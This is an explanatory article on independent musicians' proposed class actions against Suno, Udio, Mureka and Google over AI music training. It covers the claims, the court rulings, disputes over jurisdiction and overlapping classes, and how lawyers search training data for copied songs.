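# Class actions for independent musicians over AI training: the cases against Suno and Udio

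## What are these class actions, and what happened in July 2026?

In July 2026 two American law firms, Delgado Entertainment Law and Hagens Berman, were urging independent musicians to join two lawsuits against Suno and Udio, the two leading makers of AI music generators. The country singer Tony Justice brought both suits. He alleges that the companies copied his songs and those of thousands of other musicians to train their software, without asking or paying. Each suit is a proposed class action, meaning that a few people are suing on behalf of a large group but a court has not yet agreed to let them. An independent musician here is an artist who owns or controls their recordings and songs and has no deal with a major label, though the exact definition differs slightly between the complaints.

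Justice sued Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts on 14 June 2025, and Udio in the federal court in New York two days later. (Udio appears in the court papers as Uncharted Labs, its corporate name.) Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Fresh IP Claims From Independent Artists* reported that month that Krystle Delgado, the lead lawyer, was inviting independent artists to join as plaintiffs. But on 24 July 2026, VICE's *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) described the suits as "in the works", and its summary line called them new.

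Most of the changes came on 22 June 2026. Hagens Berman (2026), a large Seattle firm that specialises in suing companies on behalf of big groups, announced that its lawyers were joining Delgado's on both cases. The firm once represented 13 US states against the tobacco industry and values that settlement at $260 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide (2026). Suno and Udio therefore now face opponents who can afford a long fight. The same day, the two firms filed a new version of the Udio complaint. It added a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, according to MLex's *Song owners file second amended US complaint against Udio* (2026).

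The number of musicians signing up also grew, though neither source gives an exact total. Boisvert, citing the campaign's website, counts at least 1,300 people, plus several producers, DJs, critics and songwriters listed there by name. The Nashville public radio station WPLN puts the total "in the thousands". It also reports that the number doubled within 72 hours in June, after The Atlantic published an investigation into collections of music that AI companies may have used for training. The two totals don't quite match, but it seems safe to say that well over a thousand musicians had signed up by late July, many of them in June.

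The lawsuits still name only three plaintiffs, all connected to Justice, although WPLN calls the people who signed up plaintiffs too and Delgado talks about a "plaintiff list". Filling in a form on a website does not by itself make anyone a party to a lawsuit. In a YouTube video, Delgado promises to search the two companies' databases for the songs of those who sign up, which she can do only once the companies hand over the data, voluntarily or because a judge orders it. Joining costs nothing up front. Hagens Berman tells musicians that class members never pay legal fees and that the court will set the lawyers' share of any settlement.

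### Tony Justice and the labels' cases

Justice lives in Tennessee and drives a truck full-time. His lawyers credit him with more than 100,000 album sales and 21 million YouTube views, and his best-known song, "Last of the Cowboys", has passed eight million streams. For now, the only plaintiffs representing everyone else are Justice and two companies he owns: 5th Wheel Records, his label, and My Heartland Publishing, under whose name he registers many of his songs.

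He sued separately because he thinks the bigger cases leave people like him out. On 24 June 2024, the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, coordinated the two suits. The original filing against Suno, Glennon, Ellzey, Montgomery and colleagues' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), describes independent artists as "left without a seat at the table" in that litigation.

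This is right about who gets paid. Record companies sue over recordings they own, and any damages or licence fees go to them. Sony's original case against Udio, for instance, concerns 333 works. Sony tried to add 30,442 more in May 2026 and Judge Alvin K. Hellerstein refused, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (2026). Justice would receive nothing from an award for those 333 works. But a ruling on the law could still matter a great deal to him, because the same judges have his cases. Hellerstein also has Justice's case against Udio, and in Massachusetts Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV has both Justice's case against Suno and the labels' first case against the company.

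Justice's lawyers also claim that independents own most of the songs Suno copied. They infer this from Suno's statement to the Massachusetts court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, reasoning that a collection that large, taken from the open internet, must be mostly independent music. They may well be right, but the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* gives no count, and only the training data could settle the question.

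Meanwhile, some of the labels have settled their own cases, and the others have filed new ones. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies that November, each in return for a licensing deal. That left only Sony suing Udio, and Sony and Universal suing Suno. Sony filed another suit against Udio in July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Court declines to dismiss independent artists' copyright class action against Udio* (2026). On 18 September, Sony and Universal sued Suno again. *Universal, Sony Expand IP Battle With AI Music Startup* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that they had found "millions" of copyrighted songs in Suno's training data and that the judge had not let them add these to the first case.

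The second suit against Suno covers at least 60,202 recordings and targets the company's newest models, known as v6. Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) quotes Suno's statement that the claims are "fundamentally flawed on both the facts and the law." At the end of October, Suno asked the court to pause the new suit until the main rulings in the earlier one, Muyskens reported in *AI Music Startup Wants Labels' Second IP Suit Paused* (2026).

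These filings also show that Sony had access to Udio's training data by May 2026, which is how it found its 30,442 extra recordings. This contradicts the July coverage, in which WPLN and Boisvert both presented access to the training data as something the class actions were seeking and the labels' cases had failed to win. The labels were looking for their own catalogues, though. Nobody has reported searching either company's data for the songs of the musicians now signing up, which is what Delgado is offering to do.

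### What Suno and Udio do

Both companies run websites and charge monthly fees for heavier use. A user types a request, which might include a style, a mood and some lyrics, and the software produces a finished song, usually with vocals and a full band. Suno typically takes seconds. When Justice sued, the top subscription cost $30 a month at Suno and $24 at Udio.

Udio went online on 10 April 2024, and its founders had previously worked as researchers at Google DeepMind, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Uncharted Labs, Inc*. Justice's original filing against Udio, Ellzey, Montgomery, Delgado and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2025), cites trade press reporting that users were making ten tracks a second within about a month of the launch. Suno said publicly in February 2026 that it had two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, and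 in June investors valued it at $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. Justice's lawyers had put its value at about $500 million a year earlier.

The dispute is about how this software is made. Engineers collect an enormous number of recordings, pair them with text descriptions, and use them to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch, the training process compares the network's output with what it should have produced and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can produce new audio on request.

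Training a model involves copying works repeatedly. A May 2025 report from the US Copyright Office, which Justice's lawyers quote at length, describes developers downloading works, converting them to other formats, moving them to fast storage and then feeding them to the model in batches. The lawyers add that the songs stay inside the network permanently and that nobody can delete them. The Office is more cautious, writing that the weights *may* contain copies of works in the training data.

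In its August 2024 answer to the labels, Suno wrote that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, excluding those behind paywalls or passwords. According to Justice's lawyers, Udio acknowledged in its own answer only that it trained on "publicly available" sources. Both companies have thus admitted to training on music that anyone could find online, but they maintain that this was fair use, a US legal defence that permits some copying without permission. Justice's lawyers overstate these admissions when they call them admissions of infringement.

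### The two copyrights in a song, and what Justice claims

Every recorded song has two copyrights. One protects the composition, which is the melody and words, and the other protects the sound recording, which is a particular recorded performance. A cover is a new sound recording of the same composition. For major-label artists, different companies usually hold the two rights, with a publisher owning the composition and a label owning the recording. Independent musicians often hold both, a point Justice's lawyers stress in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), their revised filing against Suno.

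The list that the lawyers attached to the original complaints included only sound recordings. The September 2025 revision added My Heartland Publishing as a third plaintiff, along with the compositions. The lawyers now rely on those compositions for part of their case about the songs that Suno generates.

A copyright owner has a set of exclusive rights, and Justice began with two of them. The two original complaints made the same pair of claims, one against each company:

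- **Reproduction** (Section 106(1) of the Copyright Act): the company copied the songs without permission in order to train its model.
- **Derivative works** (Section 106(2)): the company used the songs to make new works based on them, which also needs the owner's permission.

For both, Justice asked for a court order to stop the infringement and for damages of up to $150,000 per work. The Suno case later grew to four claims, which the law firm Loeb & Loeb lists in *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026). One added claim concerns stream ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of audio that a service offers only for streaming. Justice alleges that Suno got past YouTube's technical barriers to do this. The other added claim is under Tennessee's consumer protection law.

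Artists own the copyright in a song as soon as they write it down or record it, but the owner of a US work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Many working musicians never do. Justice's *First Amended Complaint* puts these musicians in a separate subclass, which makes no federal infringement claim. It lists money, disability and the lack of a computer or reliable internet as reasons for not registering. For a musician thinking of signing up, registration therefore affects which claims they could share in.

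### From complaint to trial

A US class action starts with a complaint, in which the named plaintiffs set out what they think happened and which laws it broke. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that some or all of the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true. The judge has to assume at this stage that those facts are true, so a plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't proved anything yet. When judges dismiss a claim, they often let the plaintiff rewrite it, which is one reason complaints come in first and second amended versions.

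The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and data and make its witnesses available for questioning under oath. Discovery is the most important stage in a case about AI training, because the evidence of what went into the model is on the defendant's servers. At some point the plaintiffs also ask for class certification, which allows the case to go ahead on behalf of a defined group. If the judge refuses, Justice and his companies can continue only on their own behalf.

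After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on issues where nobody seriously disputes the material facts. Any remaining issues go to a jury trial, because Justice has demanded a jury. The parties can settle at any time, but a settlement that binds a certified class needs the judge's approval.

The labels' first case against Suno, which has no class to certify, gives an idea of the pace. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) gives a timetable from December 2025. Most fact discovery was due by 6 March 2026 and work with expert witnesses by 10 July. Motions for summary judgment were due on 14 August 2026, nearly 26 months after the labels sued.

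The stages can also overlap. The labels added a stream-ripping claim in September 2025, and on 18 August 2026 Saylor ruled on whether to dismiss it, four days after the date for summary judgment motions. The Justice cases are well behind. Fourteen months after Justice sued Suno, that case had only just got past the motion to dismiss.

### Timeline of the Justice cases

- **14 and 16 June 2025:** Justice and 5th Wheel Records sue Suno in Massachusetts, then Udio in New York.
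- **18 August 2025:** Suno asks the court to cut the claim that its generated songs infringe, as noted on the case page Law360's *Justice et al v. Suno, Inc* (2025).
- **22 September 2025:** Justice's lawyers file the amended Suno complaint, with My Heartland Publishing as third plaintiff.
- **November 2025:** The two sides argue in writing over Suno's second motion to dismiss. Justice's lawyers file their opposition on the 10th, and Saylor gives Suno until the 21st to reply, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants Suno leave to file reply to Anthony Justice's opposition* (2025).
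- **21 May 2026:** The New York court lets the DMCA claim against Udio proceed. It dismisses the claim about Udio's generated songs, with permission to rewrite it, and a state-law claim.
- **22 June 2026:** Hagens Berman joins both cases, and the lawyers file the second amended Udio complaint.
- **3 August 2026:** A judge in Illinois transfers a separate class action against Udio, by the musician David Woulard and others, to the New York court. Udio had called it and the Justice case "substantially duplicative", as Music Business Worldwide reported.
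- **20 August 2026:** Saylor refuses to dismiss the derivative-works and stream-ripping claims against Suno and throws out the Tennessee claim. Suno had not challenged the reproduction claim, so three of the four claims go on to discovery, Music Business Worldwide reported.

News coverage from September to early December 2026 includes no report of a later ruling in either Justice case or of a decision on certifying a class, though many procedural orders go unreported. Late-November headlines about a judge refusing to dismiss "the Suno class action" concern a different suit, which the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery filed in August 2026 over the use of artists' names and voices (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

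## Which other class actions have independent musicians filed?

Between October 2025 and March 2026, a group of independent musicians led by David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, filed four proposed class actions in the federal court in Chicago. They sued Udio, then Suno, then the companies behind a music generator called Mureka, and finally Google. The Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy represents them. The only ruling the press has reported in these cases decided which court should hear the Udio case.

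| Case and number | Filed | Court and judge | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice v. Suno, 25-cv-11739 | 14 June 2025 | Massachusetts, Saylor | Three of four claims survive (August 2026) |
| Justice v. Uncharted Labs (Udio), 25-cv-05026 | 16 June 2025 | New York, Hellerstein | Second amended complaint (June 2026) |
| Woulard v. Uncharted Labs (Udio), 25-cv-12613 in Illinois | 15 October 2025 | Illinois, Ellis; now New York | Transfer on 3 August 2026 |
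| Woulard v. Suno, 25-cv-12684 | 16 October 2025 | Illinois, Wood | Motion to dismiss or transfer pending (August 2026) |
| Attack the Sound v. Kunlun Tech (Mureka), 25-cv-15354 | 17 December 2025 | Illinois, Gottschall | No ruling reported |
| Kogon v. Google, 26-cv-02582 | 6 March 2026 | Illinois, Harjani | Motion to dismiss pending (August 2026) |

### The musicians suing Udio and Suno

The same ten plaintiffs sued both Udio and Suno. Eight are in Illinois, one in Georgia and one in California. Most of them make music in their spare time, judging by Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2025) against Udio. Woulard sings in the R&B band Attack the Sound, whose management company is also a plaintiff. Stan and James Burjek, a father and son, record folk rock at home in Shorewood, Illinois. The four members of the Chicago band Directrix earn what their lawyers call a modest income from streaming and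 concerts. Michael Mell is a songwriter and producer in Atlanta.

Magnus Fiennes is the exception. He has scored 15 seasons of the BBC series *Death in Paradise* and has written or produced music for Shakira and the Spice Girls. He counts as independent because he owns some of his work outright, including the music rights to *Freefonix*, a children's series with more than 80 songs that he co-wrote.

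Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2025) against Suno is nearly identical to the one filed against Udio a day earlier. In both, the musicians allege that the company copied their songs to train its models and then kept the copies in a central library for longer than it needed them. The library allegation could matter a lot because, even if a court decides that training is fair use, the musicians can still argue that storing the copies was not.

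### How Woulard's case against Udio differs from Justice's

Woulard's case is much broader. The amended complaint of 7 January 2026 has 14 counts, which Music Business Worldwide (2026) breaks down as follows:

- seven for copyright infringement
- three under the DMCA
- one under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers voiceprints
- one under the Illinois Right of Publicity Act
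- one for deceptive trade practices
- one for unjust enrichment, meaning that Udio profited unfairly at the musicians' expense

Justice's case against Udio is narrower. Besides the basic claim of copying, it has involved claims about digital locks, derivative works and Tennessee consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

Part of the difference is that Woulard's lawyers treat the recording, the lyrics and the rest of the composition (melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement) as separate things that Udio copied. They allege that Udio collected lyrics from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that includes lyrics sites such as Genius and AZLyrics. They also accuse Udio of encouraging its users to infringe and of profiting when they do.

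Like Justice, Woulard's group alleges that Udio violated the DMCA by getting around technical barriers to obtain recordings. The group also alleges that Udio removed or falsified copyright management information, the data identifying a work and its owner. A separate part of the DMCA, Section 1202, forbids this.

Woulard's lawyers also try to avoid relying on the generated songs, writing that their claims don't depend on whether anything Udio produces matches a particular work. This looks sensible, because the two courts hearing Justice's cases disagreed about claims based on generated songs. *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims* (Moreno, 2026) reported that the New York court dismissed his claim and the Massachusetts court let it proceed. But to show that Udio encouraged its users to infringe, the musicians would presumably still have to show that some of the users' songs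 infringe.

### Mureka and Google

The musicians filed the Mureka case on 17 December 2025 against Kunlun Tech, a Chinese company, and Skywork AI, based in Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Indie Artists File IP Lawsuit Over Another AI Music Platform* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the companies market Mureka as a "global AI music factory". The main allegation is again that they copied recordings and compositions to make a competing product. Loevy & Loevy's *American Musicians Sue Mureka* calls this the first federal lawsuit against foreign-owned AI music generators and says that the musicians want a jury to award damages and order the companies to stop.

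The musicians suing foreign companies may also have to show that some of the copying took place in the United States, because American copyright law generally doesn't reach copying that happens entirely abroad. But it could be easier to establish that an American court has power over these defendants. For federal claims, the judge can count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no single state's courts have power over it.

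The Google case concerns Lyria 3, the music generator in Google's Gemini app. The musicians say Google trained it on 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). On 8 June 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the musicians had licensed their songs to YouTube by uploading them, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. The case was still before Judge Sunil Harjani on 29 August, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026).

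Jamendo and Poseidon Wave also each sued Suno and then withdrew. The case against Suno led by Isbell and Lowery relies on publicity and privacy law and had 20 named plaintiffs by late November.

### Can a court in Illinois hear these cases?

So far, the Woulard cases against Udio and Suno have mostly been about where the companies can be sued. A court needs personal jurisdiction, or legal power over the defendant. A company can always be sued where it is incorporated or has its main place of business, which means Delaware or New York for Udio and Delaware or Massachusetts for Suno. A court in any other state has jurisdiction only if the company deliberately directed its activities at that state and the lawsuit arises from those activities.

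Suno (2026) set out its objections in a motion filed on 13 January. The musicians had responded to its earlier objections to the original complaint by adding dozens of paragraphs about Suno's links to Illinois. Their simplest argument is that people in Illinois can use the service and pay for it. Suno replies that this is true in every state. Under the federal appeals court decisions that bind Illinois judges, even a highly interactive website isn't enough unless the company targets the state's market.

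In its motion, Suno contrasts itself with Bumble, the dating app. Andrea Wood, the judge in the Suno case, had earlier ruled that Illinois users could sue Bumble there. Bumble had allegedly put up billboards in Chicago, held happy hours and sponsored a booth at the Lollapalooza festival. Suno points out that the musicians allege no such local marketing in its case. It also cites a Tennessee decision that music publishers couldn't sue Anthropic in that state merely because people there could use its chatbot, Claude.

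The musicians also argue that Illinois has jurisdiction because Suno uses Cloudflare, a security company that allegedly routes Illinois users' traffic through servers in the state. Suno responds that Cloudflare chooses the servers based on the user's location. The routing seems a weak basis for jurisdiction, since it depends on another company's equipment and has little to do with how Suno trained its models.

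The voiceprint claim has a closer connection to Illinois than the copyright claims do. Woulard and several others recorded their vocals in Illinois, and they allege that Suno took biometric data from Illinois residents. Suno says that it didn't single out Illinois voices and that harm felt in a state isn't enough to give that state's courts jurisdiction. Suno's position looks strong on the copyright claims, because the musicians don't seem to allege that it copied songs or trained models in Illinois.

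Udio similarly argued that operating a website accessible nationwide does not give an Illinois court authority over how it developed its technology, according to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. In *Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 6 February, Udio added that it had no employees or operations in Illinois.

### The transfer to New York

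On 3 August 2026 Judge Sara Ellis refused to dismiss the Udio case but moved it to New York. This was Udio's second choice, since it had asked for a transfer if she wouldn't dismiss the case. Some headlines made the ruling sound like a win for the musicians, while *Udio Can't Shake Off Copyright Suit, But Gets It Moved To NY* (Lidgett, 2026) gives both parts of the ruling.

Ellis did not decide whether Udio had broken any law. Udio can still ask the New York court to dismiss the case, although its main objection should disappear there, because Udio says its main operations are in New York. The Illinois claims can move with the case, since federal judges in one state often apply the law of another. But the musicians lost more than nine months arguing about where to sue, and they still have to face any new motion to dismiss.

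Suno's motion was apparently still undecided at the end of August, more than seven months after Suno filed it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), dated 31 August, still shows the case with Wood, and no later ruling has been reported. Wood doesn't have to follow Ellis, but the two cases have the same plaintiffs and nearly the same complaint, so a transfer to Massachusetts, where Saylor has the related cases, seems most likely.

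### What courts can do when two classes overlap

Moving the cases would not settle who represents independent musicians. Justice and Woulard both want to represent owners of recordings and compositions nationwide. Suno notes that Woulard's proposed class against it excludes Justice and his companies, but not the other musicians they hope to represent. The same songwriter could therefore belong to both proposed classes without having contacted either set of lawyers.

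This could lead two judges to reach different conclusions about the same group. A company facing two sets of lawyers may also try to settle with whichever will accept less, and an approved settlement can end the claims of class members who were counting on the other case.

Under the first-to-file rule, a judge can dismiss the later of two cases, or stay (pause) it until the earlier one ends, if they have substantially the same claims, parties and remedies. In class actions, courts focus more on comparing the proposed classes than the named plaintiffs. Suno argued in January that the Illinois claims about voices were only variations on Justice's Tennessee claim, because both concerned the misuse of artists' identities. That argument is weaker now that Saylor has dismissed the Tennessee claim, because Justice's case against Suno no longer has an equivalent claim.

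Transfer is less drastic than dismissal because the later case continues in another court. The judge considers which court would be more convenient for the parties and witnesses and whether a move would serve the interests of justice. Which case was filed first is one of several factors. The location of Suno's and Udio's staff and records favors their home courts.

Once the cases are in the same court, a judge can consolidate them. The cases may then share only hearings and deadlines, or the lawyers may write a single new complaint. Two groups suing Google over AI training in California filed one, the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024), which replaced their separate filings.

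The judge can also appoint interim lead counsel, the lawyers who act for the whole proposed class until the court decides whether to certify it. They usually control the strategy and any settlement talks. The judge chooses them based on the work each firm has done on the case, its experience, its knowledge of the law and the money it can spend. In New York, Delgado and Hagens Berman could argue that Justice sued first and has already defeated a motion to dismiss a disputed claim. Loevy & Loevy could answer that its case covers more, especially the use of musicians' voices. The judge could also appoint lawyers from both cases to work together.

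Udio and Suno each asked for dismissal, a stay or a transfer. Neither company asked in its motion for consolidation or the appointment of lead counsel, which plaintiffs' lawyers request more often. No report up to early December 2026 mentions either set of lawyers doing so.

It is also unclear whether the New York court has linked Woulard's case with Justice's. Three other suits against Udio were already there when Woulard's arrived, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Udio wins transfer of Woulard's lawsuit to SDNY* (2026), but the site's map of 31 August listed no judge for Woulard's case. The court may well assign it to Hellerstein. It appears to have already moved Justice's case to him, since Law360's *Justice et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025) names a different judge, Margaret Garnett. Even if Hellerstein had both class actions, they would remain separate unless he consolidated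 them.

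## How can a musician find out whether a song was used for training?

As of early December 2026, musicians cannot reliably check on their own whether Suno or Udio trained on a song. Both companies keep their training data secret, and people can rarely tell from a generated song which recordings the software learned from. In June 2026 The Atlantic published searchable databases that show whether a song was circulating among AI developers, but not whether Suno or Udio used it. The only method that has worked is searching the companies' files during a lawsuit. Universal and Sony took about a year to do this with Suno's files.

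### How a recording becomes training data

Sony set out the process in its second complaint against Udio, filed in July 2026. It alleges that Udio took roughly these steps:

1. Udio downloaded huge numbers of recordings from sites such as YouTube, with information about each one, and stored them.
2. It removed material it didn't want and put the rest into standard formats.
3. It made further copies and encoded them in a form the model could process. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, typically 44,100 per second for each channel, and engineers usually compress it into a much shorter sequence before training.
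4. It trained the model on these sequences.
5. It refined the model further, probably using the same recordings again.

One song can therefore exist in several copies before training begins. Sony also alleges that Udio kept the downloaded files to train later models. If so, those files are the best evidence of what Udio copied.

Customers use the finished model and never see the training files. The model contains no list of the songs it was trained on, and any one song among millions will usually have changed its weights only slightly. Udio says its model doesn't store copies of any recordings, and Suno says its model isn't a library of existing music.

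On 31 July 2026, a German court rejected a similar argument from Suno, ruling in a case brought by the songwriters' society GEMA that Suno's model did contain protected songs. The judges relied on generated songs that matched the originals too closely to be chance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. CMS, another law firm, reports that the court also ordered Suno to provide information about its use of the works.

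Getting a model to imitate a song will probably provide the most useful evidence when the song is famous. The labels used detailed prompts to get Suno to imitate well-known recordings, which is how they chose the 560 works in their first complaint. Suno replied that hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" exist, so a familiar melody doesn't show which one it copied. Cover versions are less of a problem for an independent musician with an obscure song, but the model is also less likely to have memorised the song. If Suno fails to imitate it, the musician learns almost nothing about whether Suno trained on it.

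### What Suno and Udio have admitted

Suno has said more about its training data than Udio has. In its answer of 1 August 2024, Suno (2024) acknowledged that the "tens of millions" of recordings it used presumably included some owned by the labels. In its answer of 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted that it took training audio from YouTube using YT-DLP, a free program that downloads online video and audio. It repeated the YouTube admission on 20 October in response to the labels' second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

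Udio has never said how many recordings it used. Its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024), filed on the same day as Suno's first answer, refers only to "many recordings", again presumably including some of the labels'. In its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), dated 29 April, Udio admitted that it took training audio from YouTube. On 27 August it said it had obtained some of its data with YT-DLP, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’*. Neither company accepts that these downloads were unlawful.

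If a musician's songs were on YouTube before the companies collected their data, these admissions make copying quite plausible. Suno's 2024 claim to have used essentially all the music of reasonable quality on the open internet would cover almost any well-recorded song that was free to hear online at the time, but it is hard to take literally. Spotify offers more than 100 million tracks, and most of them are probably on YouTube too, so a collection of tens of millions must leave out a lot of music. Suno also hasn't explained what it counts as reasonable quality.

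The admissions also don't name any artist. Even after Sony matched 30,117 of its recordings to Udio's data, Udio said it didn't know enough to accept the results. Suno likewise says it doesn't know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings in their second suit.

A general admission of copying doesn't prove an individual musician's claim. Suno's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 June, relies on the rule that a copyright owner has to prove both ownership and copying for each work. Justice can use Suno's admissions to show that it copied music on a huge scale, but he would still need evidence about "Last of the Cowboys" to win damages for that song.

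### What The Atlantic's databases show

In June 2026 Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, reported finding four large music datasets that AI developers were sharing with one another. The magazine then made them searchable through AI Watchdog, its project on training data. One dataset has about 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each, according to an extract in beSpacific's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*.

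The largest dataset lists tracks on YouTube and came from LAION, a nonprofit that builds public datasets for AI research. Schmahl, writing for the music technology site Gearnews, notes that most of the datasets contain only links to songs. A developer would still have to download the audio to train on it. One of the smaller datasets began as the Free Music Archive, which the New Jersey radio station WFMU started for fans in 2009.

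Many independent musicians searched for their names and found their work. Robert Koch, a Los Angeles composer who records as Robot Koch, found more than 200 of his songs, according to Straight Arrow News' *Their music may have trained AI. No one asked them either way*.

A match doesn't prove that Suno or Udio used the song, though. Simpson's *Is your track in the datasets* quotes The Atlantic's warning that companies may leave out some works in a dataset when they train. They also often use several datasets, so a song that doesn't appear in the search could still have been used. Some datasets list the same work more than once, so the number of results may overstate how many of a musician's songs are there.

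For the cases against Suno and Udio, a match in the LAION dataset mainly confirms that a song was on YouTube when the dataset was compiled. This is useful because both companies admit downloading from YouTube, but a musician can often show the same thing with the upload date on their own channel. To connect the datasets to either company, lawyers would need further evidence, such as a copy on the company's servers or an email about downloading one.

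Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) says that secrecy about training data has made it harder for artists to build a legal case. The Atlantic's databases help a little, mostly by giving musicians a reason to ask whether their songs were used.

### How lawyers can search the training data

The major labels got access to both companies' training data through their lawsuits, contrary to WPLN's July 2026 report. The labels' lawyers have been able to inspect Udio's data since 20 March 2025 and first inspected Suno's on 15 April 2025.

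Suno refused to hand over a list of its training data before the labels sued. It says the choice of training data reflects important decisions about how it built its model, and that the Recording Industry Association of America never promised to keep the information from Suno's competitors. Once the lawsuit began, the two sides agreed on rules for inspecting the data in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers.

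The labels used Audible Magic, a company whose software recognises recordings from their sound, because reading through millions of file names would have been slow and unreliable. Many songs share a title, and online files are often mislabelled. UMG Recordings' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), filed on 21 May, explains how the search worked.

First, the labels' experts created an audio fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the sound. This began on 3 November 2025 and took two full weeks over two trips to the secure room. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, which compared them with the recordings that copyright owners had submitted to its database. That stage ended on 2 January 2026. For each match, the results gave the artist, the title, the company that had submitted the recording and the International Standard Recording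 Code (ISRC), which identifies one particular recording.

Universal and Sony found millions of matches. They still had to check which recordings they owned and could sue over, so Sony's staff compared the ISRCs with its copyright registrations by hand. The labels eventually selected 61,026 recordings.

After Judge Saylor kept the search results out of the first case, the labels based a second suit on them, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

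Each side blames the other for how long the search took. Suno says the labels went weeks without replying and proposed plans that would have put its security at risk. The labels say Suno agreed to the first stage in June 2025, then withdrew its consent as their experts were preparing to travel. Magistrate Judge Levenson suggested testing a sample of the data first.

Justice's lawyers could probably move faster, since they can ask for the same procedure instead of inventing one. But three things would make a search for independent musicians harder:

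- Audible Magic can recognise only recordings that somebody has submitted to it. The lawyers may need to fingerprint their clients' songs themselves and compare them with Suno's files directly.
- A fingerprint identifies a recording, not the composition. It wouldn't find another band's cover of a musician's song, even though copying that cover also copies the composition.
- The lawyers would have to check ownership and registration for thousands of people, many of whom don't have a record company's archives.

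Musicians who have signed up can help with this by gathering their ISRCs, registration certificates, original audio files and the date they first put each song online. Distributors usually assign the ISRCs, so musicians who don't know theirs can often find them in their distributor account.

Some of this work may already have been done in the labels' case against Suno. When the labels wanted to see which recordings belonged to other companies, Suno objected that this would give them an unfair advantage over competitors. The two sides agreed that the labels' experts would receive the full results but anonymise matches for everyone else. Those results could well include recordings by independent musicians whose distributors use Audible Magic. Justice's lawyers could ask the court for them, although Suno would probably object and the confidentiality rules in the labels' case might be an obstacle.

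### Do independents make up most of the training data?

Justice's lawyers claim that they do, and the labels' search of Suno's data offers some support.

Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably means at least 20 million. Universal and Sony say they matched "millions" of them, which would normally mean fewer than ten million. On those figures, the two companies' recordings make up less than half of the training data. This is a rough estimate based on lawyers' wording, and it leaves out Warner, which had settled with Suno before the search ended.

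Even if the three majors together owned less than half, independent musicians wouldn't necessarily own the rest, which could include recordings from larger independent labels, foreign music, amateur covers and several copies of the same song. But some of the majors' matches may be independent music, because the labels counted any recording that one of their affiliates had submitted to Audible Magic, and Sony owns The Orchard, a distributor that works with many independent artists and labels.

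Suno and Udio wrote in 2024 that the major labels probably control well over 75% of the recordings that Americans tend to listen to. This doesn't contradict Justice's claim, because a few hits can account for a large share of what people hear but a tiny share of the recordings online.

There is much less evidence for Udio. Sony says it found hundreds of thousands of its works in Udio's data, but the public doesn't know how many files there were in total. The labels learned this number in discovery, and Udio asked the court to keep it secret, arguing that competitors could use it to compare their datasets with Udio's. Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026), filed on 8 June, argues that the total alone reveals nothing about how Udio built its models. Suno made a similar request that month, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Suno seeks impoundment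 of total number of audio files* (2026).

Universal and Sony probably own less than half of the music Suno used, and independent musicians quite possibly own more than half. The totals alone wouldn't settle this, but combining them with the labels' anonymised matches would allow a much better estimate. Justice can win without showing that independents own a majority, which matters more for how much they could demand in a settlement and for their argument that deals with the major labels leave out most of the people whose music Suno and Udio copied.

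### Bills that would require disclosure

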